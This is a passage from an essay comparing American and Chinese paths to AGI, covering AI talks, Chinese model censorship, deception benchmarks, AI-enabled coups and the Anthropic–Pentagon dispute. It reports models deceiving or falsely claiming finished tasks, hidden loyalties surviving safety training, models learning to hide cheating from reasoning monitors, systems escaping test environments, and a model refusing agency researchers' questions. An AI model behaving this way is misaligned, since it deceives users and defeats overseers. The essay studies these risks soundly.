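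CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls against China. DeepSeek and its American rivals have released newer models since then. A model that obeys a criminal is also different from one that pursues its own aims. Even so, CAISI's test results are consistent with the grades. American developers take more care beforehand, which is the best evidence that an American lead carries a lower risk of losing control. This advantage is modest, because even the best American developers still have no adequate plan for systems much more capable than today's. China's advantage is its authority to stop every company at once, which would matter only if the leadership recognised the danger in time.

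### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Either country could stop more easily if it knew that the other would stop too. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while China's State Council called them the China–US AI Dialogue (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next round was due by November.

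The plans for that round were more specific. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would meet in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. The line could help whichever country leads, because an AI that escaped in one country could reach computers in the other within minutes.

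Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump more broadly that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA found no mention of the military agreement in the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

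Rivalry continued alongside the talks. The Commerce Department's new limits on renting chips abroad came three days before the meeting, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analyst argued that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after losing the midterm elections. By December 2026 the talks had led to a promised alert channel, a plan to share testing methods and an unwritten understanding about military AI. None of these obliges either government to stop a company from training a system it cannot control.

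## What censorship does to safety

A government can censor people, for example by deleting an engineer's post about an accident, and this affects whether anyone hears about a dangerous system. It can also make companies censor their AI models, so that a model refuses or dodges certain questions. Censorship is different from falsehood, since a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre contains no false statement, and models everywhere make errors about medicine or law that have nothing to do with censorship. But training a model to dodge or misstate facts might affect whether anyone can trust it.

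### What Chinese law requires of a model

China's content rules of August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI, require companies to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company whose service needs a security assessment must register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before release. By November 2025 companies had registered 611 generative AI services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

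The social scientists Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as an extension of China's existing internet censorship. The state leaves the censoring to companies, monitors them, and can fine or close those that fail.

The 2024 requirements from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out how to test whether a model complies with the law. A developer must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions testers ask from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably and cannot pass by refusing all political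 questions.

Companies comply by dropping suspect sources from the training data, training the model to refuse or to give acceptable answers, and filtering what users type and what the model writes. During a CAC campaign against the "abuse" of AI in 2025, officials reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other firms had improved their filters for political content. Pan and Xu saw Baidu's Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic and then erase the conversation.

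### How much Chinese models censor

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. They took the questions from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

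They also counted answers that missed every key fact. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. BaiChuan, which refused to answer most often, gave them only about 8% of the time, so a heavily censored model doesn't always give false answers more often. In one glaring error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

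Chinese models might differ from American ones for reasons other than government rules, such as the text they learn from. To check this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English and found that language mattered much less than where the model came from. They also found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was a version from before the Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference. They wrote their questions in June 2023, so more recent controversies are left out.

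Counting refusals can miss much of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that, instead of refusing, four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese but only 2% in English. They did this by sending users to official channels or hedging heavily.

The US government has instead measured how often models repeat the party's claims. In 2025 tests by its AI testing centre, CAISI, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1 and 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. With a larger set of questions, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation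 of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The announcement of the DeepSeek results quotes the commerce secretary boasting that "American AI dominates", so the agency had a political reason to publish them, but Pan and Xu's independent results are consistent with them.

Some non-Chinese models also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates in Russian for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT. It also warns that some apparent refusals happen because a model doesn't recognise a politician's name.

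Censorship can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with political influence campaigns, and Chinese models helped less often than most Western ones. To find out whether this was caution or censorship, the researchers added 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. They concluded that censorship partly explained the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, complied more often with the claims about China (83%) than with harmless political claims (70%).

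### Chinese models outside China

Someone outside China can use a Chinese model through the developer's app, where the developer's filters can still apply, or run the open weights on their own computer. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, answered almost identically in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. This seems to contradict the finding that Kimi K2 Thinking is much less censored in English. One possible explanation is that an app's filters work in every language, while a model's training affects some languages more than others.

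Running the weights locally removes the developer's filters but leaves whatever the model learned in training. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes a user who ran DeepSeek this way and found that it still changed the subject and repeated official lines. TechRepublic also reports that the censorship appears to be built into the weights. Users with enough skill and computing power can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

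Chinese censorship may also affect models that no Chinese company built, because developers everywhere train on Chinese text. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in the journal Nature that found Chinese propaganda in CulturaX, an open collection of training data. Fortune adds that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a program that distinguishes sanitised Chinese text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and reports signs of censorship in every model evaluated.

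### Warnings that nobody hears

Erich Grunewald argued in Tomás B.'s thread that censorship would hide accidents. His argument was about people rather than models, and his example was the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. The first weeks of the pandemic are a better test of his argument, because people who knew of the danger tried to report it.

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group about patients with an illness like SARS. Police reprimanded him days later for making false statements. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built a computer system for hospitals to report directly to Beijing, so that local officials could not hide an outbreak. But in Wuhan, hospitals deferred to local health officials, who wanted to approve reports first. According to The New York Times, health officials in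 Beijing learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online.

China's leaders did not immediately tell the public what they knew about the virus. On 11 January, a team in Shanghai published its genome without permission, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". The Associated Press later reported that the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on 14 January that the situation was severe. The government did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. Once the leadership decided to act, it locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, within three days.

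China was slow to report and then acted forcefully, which matches the earlier comparison between noticing a danger, reporting it and acting on it. An uncontrolled AI might leave much less time to respond than a virus does, so a three-week delay could matter more than the force of the response.

Being able to warn the public helps more when a private warning has to pass through more officials. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning must pass through four officials and each passes on 70% of the warnings they receive. About 24% of warnings then reach the top. If the engineer also has an independent 30% chance of making the danger public, about 47% reach the top, the public or both. A public warning also reaches other countries, unlike a private report to the party, and they may need it if the system can spread across borders.

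Openness does not guarantee a good response. By late January 2020 Americans could read about the virus every day, yet the United States was short of tests for weeks. In a recorded interview in February, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu, while playing it down in public. The public heard the recording in September, so voters could at least learn before the November election that he had misled them.

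AI risk is not a taboo subject in China. Jackson Wagner asked under Tomás B.'s post who China's equivalents of the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were. One answer is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who joined both men in a 2024 paper in Science on extreme risks from AI. Research on Chinese social media suggests that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. A technical paper on loss of control is therefore fairly safe to publish, but an engineer who named a failing system at a favoured company and called on colleagues to stop work would be in much more danger. Wagner also asked whether workers at any Chinese laboratory had resigned in protest over safety, as several had at OpenAI, and nobody in the thread gave an example.

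Another commenter replied to Erich Grunewald that the leading laboratories in both countries are "equally opaque" because they publish little. This is partly right. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. If the US government took over AGI research, engineers might work under secrecy laws that could make a public warning a crime. But OpenAI dropped its demand within days of press reports about it, and the public also knows that American systems escaped their test environments in 2026. The two countries' laboratories may be equally secretive by choice, but American employees and journalists can do more to expose them.

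### Whether censorship teaches models to deceive

A second argument is that a model trained to give false or evasive answers about politics may learn to deceive in general. Suppose the model has learned from its data that soldiers killed protesters in 1989. If its developer rewards it for denying this, it learns that answers contradicting its own evidence can be rewarded. It might later hide other things, including its own aims.

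Narrow training can have broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, the model also became deceptive and hostile in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate class. Training a model to refuse openly may therefore affect it differently from training it to mislead users secretly. Chinese models mostly censor by refusing or deflecting, so the comparison with insecure code is loose.

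Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek's models withhold sensitive information more than they lack it. Replying to a reader, the June 2026 essay's writer cited an audit of DeepSeek that found sensitive content often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but was left out or reworded in the final answer. The writer called this censorship, not deception, and compared it to an American model that has the information needed to make methamphetamine but declines to provide it.

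Researchers can read a model's written reasoning to check whether it is planning something harmful. If censors object to political content that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, developers have a motive to train it out of the reasoning too. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Censoring the reasoning could likewise deprive safety researchers of one of their best sources of evidence, even if the model never became more inclined to lie.

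The June 2026 essay found no convincing evidence that Chinese models deceive more than American ones. Its main figures came from a comparison of open-weight models in which Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had rates of 46.77% and 58.65%. The essay doesn't explain what the test counted as deception, and the comparison included no other American models, so the figures are weak evidence about American AI in general.

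*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) points the other way. An automated monitor flagged 52% to 64% of DeepSeek-R1's responses as deceptive, compared with 8% to 15% for a model labelled "OSS", which is probably one of OpenAI's open models. But in other settings in the same paper, the OSS model's rate was about 70% or close to 100%. The questions a researcher asks can therefore affect the deception rate more than the choice of model does.

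Other tests show no consistent national pattern either. *Four Bridges* (2026) measured how often the player with private information deceived the others in a multiplayer game played by models. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested agents that use software tools under pressure, and many falsely claimed to have completed a task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) covers software engineering and separates active from passive deception.

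| Test | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| *Four Bridges* | GPT-5.6 Sol 90%, GPT-5.6 Luna 49%, GPT-5.6 Terra 6% | GLM-5.2 78% |
| *AgentDecept* | GPT-5.6 Sol 15% | GLM 5.3 FlashX 14% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, active | Gemini 3.5 Flash 91%, GPT-5.5 3% | between these two |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive | GPT-5.5 44%, Claude Opus 4.8 0% | Kimi K2.6 99% |
| *Confidently Deceptive* | OSS 8–15% | DeepSeek-R1 52–64% |

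In *Four Bridges*, three models from the same American company differed by up to 84 percentage points. Such variation makes it hard to detect any effect of nationality, let alone of censorship.

Researchers also define deception differently from test to test. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine American and Chinese models play games in which each player announces a move in public and then chooses in private. On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. But the experimenters had written the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make. Their reasoning usually showed no sign that they noticed they were doing so.

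*DecepEval* (2026) compared neutral versions of professional tasks with versions of the same tasks that added pressure, incentives, opportunities or conflicts of interest. These additions increased deception across all nine models, including those that seldom deceived otherwise. Commercial pressure to finish tasks could therefore encourage deception in both countries, with or without censorship.

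How often a model deceives is also different from how well it deceives. The June 2026 essay cites results from LieCraft, a game with hidden roles, in which Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived more skilfully than any of the Chinese models. These were older models, and the American ones may have done better only because they were more capable overall.

GLM-5 offers some evidence that censoring a model on Chinese politics doesn't necessarily make it dishonest about other subjects. When it was released in February, it had the best score of any model on a test that rewards answering "I don't know" over making something up, according to VentureBeat (2026).

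A proper test would train one copy of a model to censor and another copy of the same model to answer freely, then compare them on subjects unrelated to politics. None of these benchmarks did that. The danger is plausible, but the evidence so far doesn't show that Chinese censorship has made models more deceptive.

Censorship may make Chinese developers better at controlling AI, because they have to make a model obey detailed rules without ruining it, but this skill has not carried over to other kinds of safety. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concluded in 2024 that developers had censored their models with little loss of quality in other answers. Yet the DeepSeek model that complied with 94% of malicious requests after a common attack was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

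### Correcting a society's values

The third argument concerns a future in which people keep control of AI. If a government forbids criticism of its values, its citizens may not discover that some of those values are wrong. China's one-child policy shows how this can happen. In 2007 the researcher Yi Fuxian published a book in Hong Kong that warned of the policy's consequences, and the authorities banned it on the mainland until 2013. The ban kept a thorough case against the policy from most of the people living under it, although other Chinese scholars argued for change during those years.

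Public criticism has sometimes changed Chinese policy quickly. In 2003 a Guangzhou newspaper reported that Sun Zhigang, a young migrant worker, had died after a beating in a detention centre for people without the right residence papers. After an outcry, the government abolished that system of detention within months. Officials later jailed two of the newspaper's managers on corruption charges that many journalists considered retaliation. Prosecutions like these can discourage people from reporting other problems, even when the government has acted on the first report.

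AI could make this problem worse, because a chatbot can censor without its users noticing. It still gives some kind of answer, whereas a deleted web page leaves a gap. Pan and Xu think the harm is greatest for people who know little about a subject, since they cannot tell what is missing. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao. If most people came to rely on such systems, a new moral argument might never reach enough of them to change anything.

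### American pressure on models

All developers shape what their models say. The June 2026 essay argues that American models also frame sensitive subjects as their makers prefer. For example, it says that an American model asked whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza will reliably present both sides, an approach that many people on each side regard as propaganda. This is fair evidence that Chinese models aren't the only ones with a political outlook, but it doesn't make the two systems equivalent. American companies can choose different policies, and a user who dislikes one model can try another. In China, every company that serves the public has to meet the same political rules.

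US officials have also begun to pressure developers over what their models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should keep out of their models. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, saying their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

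The order covers only what the government buys, and developers can meet part of it by disclosing the instructions they give their models. Companies can also decline federal contracts, but the government is a large customer, and it may be cheaper to change one model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for officials. A laboratory's owners can also influence what its models say. In February 2025, users discovered that xAI had instructed its Grok model to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after the discovery became public. An American lead would therefore offer less protection if the government or a few owners gained more control over what models say.

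### Which outcomes censorship makes likelier

Censorship makes a loss of control more likely by hiding warnings, and it makes a very good future less likely by preventing a society from correcting its values. In the earlier example, lead A had a 5% chance of the best outcome (+100), a 94% chance of the middling one (+40) and a 1% chance of the worst (−100). Suppose censorship moves two percentage points from the best outcome to the middling one and two from the middling one to the worst. The average falls from 41.6 to 37.6, and the variance rises from about 373 to 690.

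The spread of outcomes does widen, but the best outcome becomes less likely, so this is not the widening claimed in the argument from variance. Someone who cares only about averages has a reason to object to this kind of censorship without accepting that spread should outweigh the average.

Censorship could widen the spread of outcomes in both directions by making officials' mistakes more alike. Suppose nine people decide together, and censorship raises the correlation between their errors from 0.2 to 0.6 because they all read the same reports. Under the formula for shared decisions, the standard deviation of the result rises from about 54% to 80% of what it would be with a single decision-maker. The extra spread includes unusually good results in principle, but a group that is missing the same facts is much more likely to overlook a danger than to arrive at an excellent policy by mistake.

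## Checks on whoever controls AGI

The case for expecting steadier outcomes under an American lead depends on checks and balances. If elections, courts, journalists and rival politicians restrain whoever governs, one person's cruelty or bad judgement does less damage. But these checks work only because rulers need other people's cooperation. A controllable AGI could do those people's work, which would weaken the checks in both countries.

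### Why rulers need other people

A ruler depends on soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes and run services, and workers to produce the wealth that the state taxes, and all of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops into the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and lawmakers met and voted within hours to end martial law.

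One officer's refusal seldom stops an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the party jailed him and used other commanders. But if a seizure of power requires ten commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only 11%. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all respond alike, so the chance that all ten obey stays near 80%. A model that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a stronger barrier than any human army. Either way, the commanders' shared power to allow or block the seizure passes to whoever decides which orders the model obeys.

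Dictators depend on other people too. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) found that regime insiders removed about two thirds of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A dictator whose guards, generals and officials were all AI systems would have much less to fear from insiders.

### Three routes to control by a few

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. It focuses mainly on heads of state, military leaders and the heads of AI companies.

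**Systems loyal to one leader.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put the leader's instructions above the law. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation, because it saves money or helps the army keep up with a rival's. By the time the leader gave an unlawful order, few people would be left who could refuse it.

**Hidden loyalties.** Someone who can influence a model's training could train it to serve them secretly while behaving normally in tests. Government agencies that bought the model would then bring the hidden loyalty into their own systems. If AI systems build the next generation of models, they could pass the loyalty on. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model.

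A few people could keep the strongest AI systems to themselves and run many copies at once, which would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a few months of exclusive use could create a large gap in capability.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI in this way, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Somebody independent of the leader must enforce all of these measures.

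These routes also increase the risk of losing control of AI. People who use AI to seize power have to trust it with weapons and administration, and they can't easily ask human experts to check it without revealing the plot. This would give a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity to take control itself.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. Replacing an army or a civil service would take AI systems far more reliable than today's, and probably large numbers of robots. Rulers are therefore likely to become less dependent on people gradually, which would give others some time to object.

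### Who would hold power in China

A Chinese company that built AGI could not realistically keep it from the Communist Party's leaders. Party rules require any company with three or more party members to have a party organisation, and a 2017 law obliges companies and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The party has also shown what can happen to businesspeople who challenge it. In November 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the regulators halted a record share sale by his company, Ant Group. Ma then disappeared from public view for about three months.

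It is less certain who within the party would control AGI. China's legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018 by 2,958 votes to two. The presidency is largely ceremonial. Xi Jinping's real power comes from leading the party and chairing the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and neither post had a formal term limit. But earlier leaders had come to give up all three posts after about ten years, and the vote signalled that Xi would stay longer.

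Rivals within the elite have sometimes checked Chinese leaders. Senior officials arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies a month after he died in 1976, and party elders forced out general secretaries in 1987 and 1989. Such moves require people with their own supporters, and Xi has left few such people in place. By January 2026 the party had removed or begun investigating five of the six officers who joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022.

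These purges may show that Xi dominates the army, or that he distrusts it. If he distrusts it, he has a strong motive to replace generals with AI systems he controls. He would hardly need to change official doctrine, which already gives the commission's chairman the final say over the armed forces.

Still, one man might not control a Chinese AGI. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor. If he died or fell ill shortly before a Chinese company built AGI, several factions might have to share control of it. A divided party leadership would be a weaker check than an independent court, but it could stop any one person from taking full control.

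### How strong the American checks are

Power is more widely divided in the United States than in China. Congress controls the budget, judges can overrule the president, and the states run elections. Erich Grunewald, defending an American lead in a comment on Tomás B.'s post, also listed the free press and many nonprofit organisations.

V-Dem (short for Varieties of Democracy), a research project based in Sweden, tries to measure such checks. Experts on each country score features of its politics, for example whether the legislature investigates the government. Typically at least five experts score each feature, so that no single opinion decides the result. V-Dem combines these scores into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, give the following scores for 2025:

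| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Rank among 179 countries | 51 | 171 |
| Elections and political freedoms | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Limits on the executive, rule of law and civil liberties | 0.75 | 0.14 |

The American score on the main index had been 0.75 a year earlier. The drop from that score was by far the largest one-year drop in V-Dem's American data, which begin in 1789. Across all countries, only 36 of 25,464 yearly scores fell further from the year before.

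Much of the decline comes from weaker checks by Congress. V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature constrains the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. The score for freedom of expression dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73. Nord and colleagues also report that President Trump dismissed independent inspectors general, who investigate misconduct, at at least 17 agencies. Inspectors general would be among the first to notice if an agency made its AI systems loyal to one person.

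Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators are among the report's critics, including Carl Henrik Knutsen, whose growth figures appeared earlier. In a commentary that Nord and colleagues printed with the report, they say they trust the data but object to "inflated language" and a lack of attention to uncertainty. They found no statistically significant change in 175 of the 179 countries' scores in 2025. But they do not dispute the American decline, which they call "the big story". V-Dem's range for the American score is 0.51 to 0.62, and even the top of that range is far below the 2024 score.

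Others doubt the method, because experts' scores are opinions. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy. Experts may simply have become more pessimistic. According to Pew Research Center, three separate ratings of American democracy, including V-Dem's, fell notably in 2025. This makes an error specific to V-Dem less likely, but the same pessimism could have affected all three. Some right-wing critics dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded". The Oregon broadcaster KTVZ notes that George Soros's foundation is one of many funders, along with the World Bank and the US National Science Foundation.

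V-Dem's experts score elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures include no new assessment of American voting. Nord and colleagues feared that the 2026 midterm elections might not be fair, partly because the Justice Department had sued 24 states for their voter records. The president's party then lost both chambers of Congress. This is good evidence that American voters could still remove politicians from power in late 2026, although a midterm election cannot replace a president.

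None of these scores covers the people who run AI companies. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees could defeat the board's formal check on him because the company could not run without them. If AI did their work, they would lose this power to protect or stop a leader. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so other investors cannot remove him.

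### The company that refused the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether an American AI company can refuse its government. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

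Officials threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instead used two other laws to bar Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, so contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with opposite results.

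In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require the government to show hostile intent. The majority also thought the ban resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department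 Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the ban was still in force in mid-November.

Anthropic was able to refuse. It kept its terms, stayed in business and won in one court. A Chinese company that defied the party could expect none of this. But the refusal harmed the company, and the Pentagon could still get AI elsewhere. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the military's classified networks, which it said contained similar limits. One company's refusal restrains a government only as far as the company's competitors insist on the same terms. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

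The ruling also affects whether AI models themselves could act as a check. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse to help with a coup, but the Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Steptoe reports that the court found the Pentagon's concern reasonable.

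Both positions have merit. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can veto lawful military operations has a worrying amount of power. In principle, a model that refused only unlawful orders would satisfy both sides, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses. But somebody has to decide what the law allows, often quickly and in secret, and if the executive alone decides, the model will not restrain it.

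### Nationalisation

The US government could go further and take over the leading laboratories, either by owning them or by directing them through contracts and emergency orders. Supporters of a takeover hope it would protect AI systems from foreign spies and make elected officials responsible for them. But a takeover would also put the strongest systems in one place, which would make it easier to gain exclusive access to them. Today a president who wanted to misuse AI would need the help of at least one company, and its competitors would have similar systems.

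American history offers both encouraging and worrying precedents. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, and he gave them back. In 1946 Congress placed nuclear technology under a civilian commission and set up its own committee to supervise it. But the government had built the first atomic bombs in such secrecy that most of Congress knew nothing about them. Truman received his first full briefing only after he became president.

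The effect of nationalisation would therefore depend on how it happened. A public project might be safer than a company with one dominant owner if the law gave Congress, the courts and outside inspectors access to it. A secret project that reported only to the president would remove most of the American checks at once.

### How the two countries could converge

If a few people gained sole control of an American AGI, the Constitution would restrain them only as long as they chose to obey it. The result would depend on who they were, as it does in an autocracy, so American outcomes would vary about as much as Chinese ones. The United States is therefore the more predictable leader only to the extent that such a concentration of power is less likely there than in China.

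The earlier numerical example can show how much this matters. Lead A had a 1% chance of the worst outcome and lead B had a 7% chance. Let A now stand for any country where power stays divided, and B for any country where a few people take control. If c is the probability that a few people take control, then

chance of the worst outcome = 1% + c × 6%.

Suppose c is 90% in China and 20% in the United States. The worst outcome then has a probability of 6.4% under a Chinese lead and 2.2% under an American one, a gap of 4.2 percentage points. If AGI raises the American c to 70%, the probability under an American lead rises to 5.2% and the gap shrinks to 1.2 points. The variance of American outcomes rises from about 709 to 1,549, compared with 1,885 for China. These probabilities are invented, but for any other values of c, the gap is still six percentage points multiplied by the difference in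 c.

The example depends on the assumption that a small group in Washington would use its power much as one in Beijing would, which may be wrong. It also leaves out partial concentration of power. If several American companies have AGI at about the same time, each could help defend the country against a group that misused its own system. The close race among the leading American laboratories makes it hard for any of them to pause, but it is an advantage here.

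### Elections before that point

Someone who accepts all this can still prefer an American lead, because nobody has that kind of power yet and Americans will vote again before anyone gets it. A commenter under Tomás B.'s post expected American politics to shift rapidly if AGI greatly changed ordinary people's economic position. The country might adopt a guaranteed income while still calling itself capitalist, much as China turned to markets after Mao while still calling itself socialist. China's turn also shows that autocracies can change course, but it had to wait for Mao to die, whereas American elections come on fixed dates.

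How much those dates help depends on how fast events move. Suppose w months pass between when voters can see that someone is trying to make their power permanent and when it is too late to stop them. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every 24 months and a president every 48. If the attempt begins at a random time, the chance that this period includes a House election is w/24, and the chance that it includes a presidential election is w/48. The chances are 25% and 12.5% with six months of warning, and 100% and 50% with two years.

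Courts can act between elections, but they can also be slow. Anthropic waited almost six months for its victory in San Francisco, and the wider dispute was unresolved more than eight months after Hegseth's decision.

Turnover also has a drawback. Nobody knows who will be president when a company builds AGI, and an election could replace a careful leader with a reckless one, which widens the range of American outcomes. But elections also give voters a chance to correct a bad choice, and they affect how officials behave. A general who expects a new government in two years has reason to fear prosecution for obeying an illegal order today. An AI system has no such fear, so this deterrent lasts only while people fill those jobs.

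Before AGI arrives, Congress could pass some of the measures that Davidson and colleagues recommend into law, such as audits for hidden loyalties in any AI system the military buys. The president could veto such a law, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In China, the next regular opportunity to limit Xi's power is the party congress due in 2027, where most of the delegates will owe their positions to his allies.

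## Whether a single ruling power could be benevolent

The argument from variance credits a CCP lead with a better chance of a benevolent singleton, a single power that runs the world for the good of everyone. For that to happen, someone in the leading country has to gain control of the world and then use it well:

P(benevolent singleton) = P(a singleton forms) × P(it is benevolent, if it forms)

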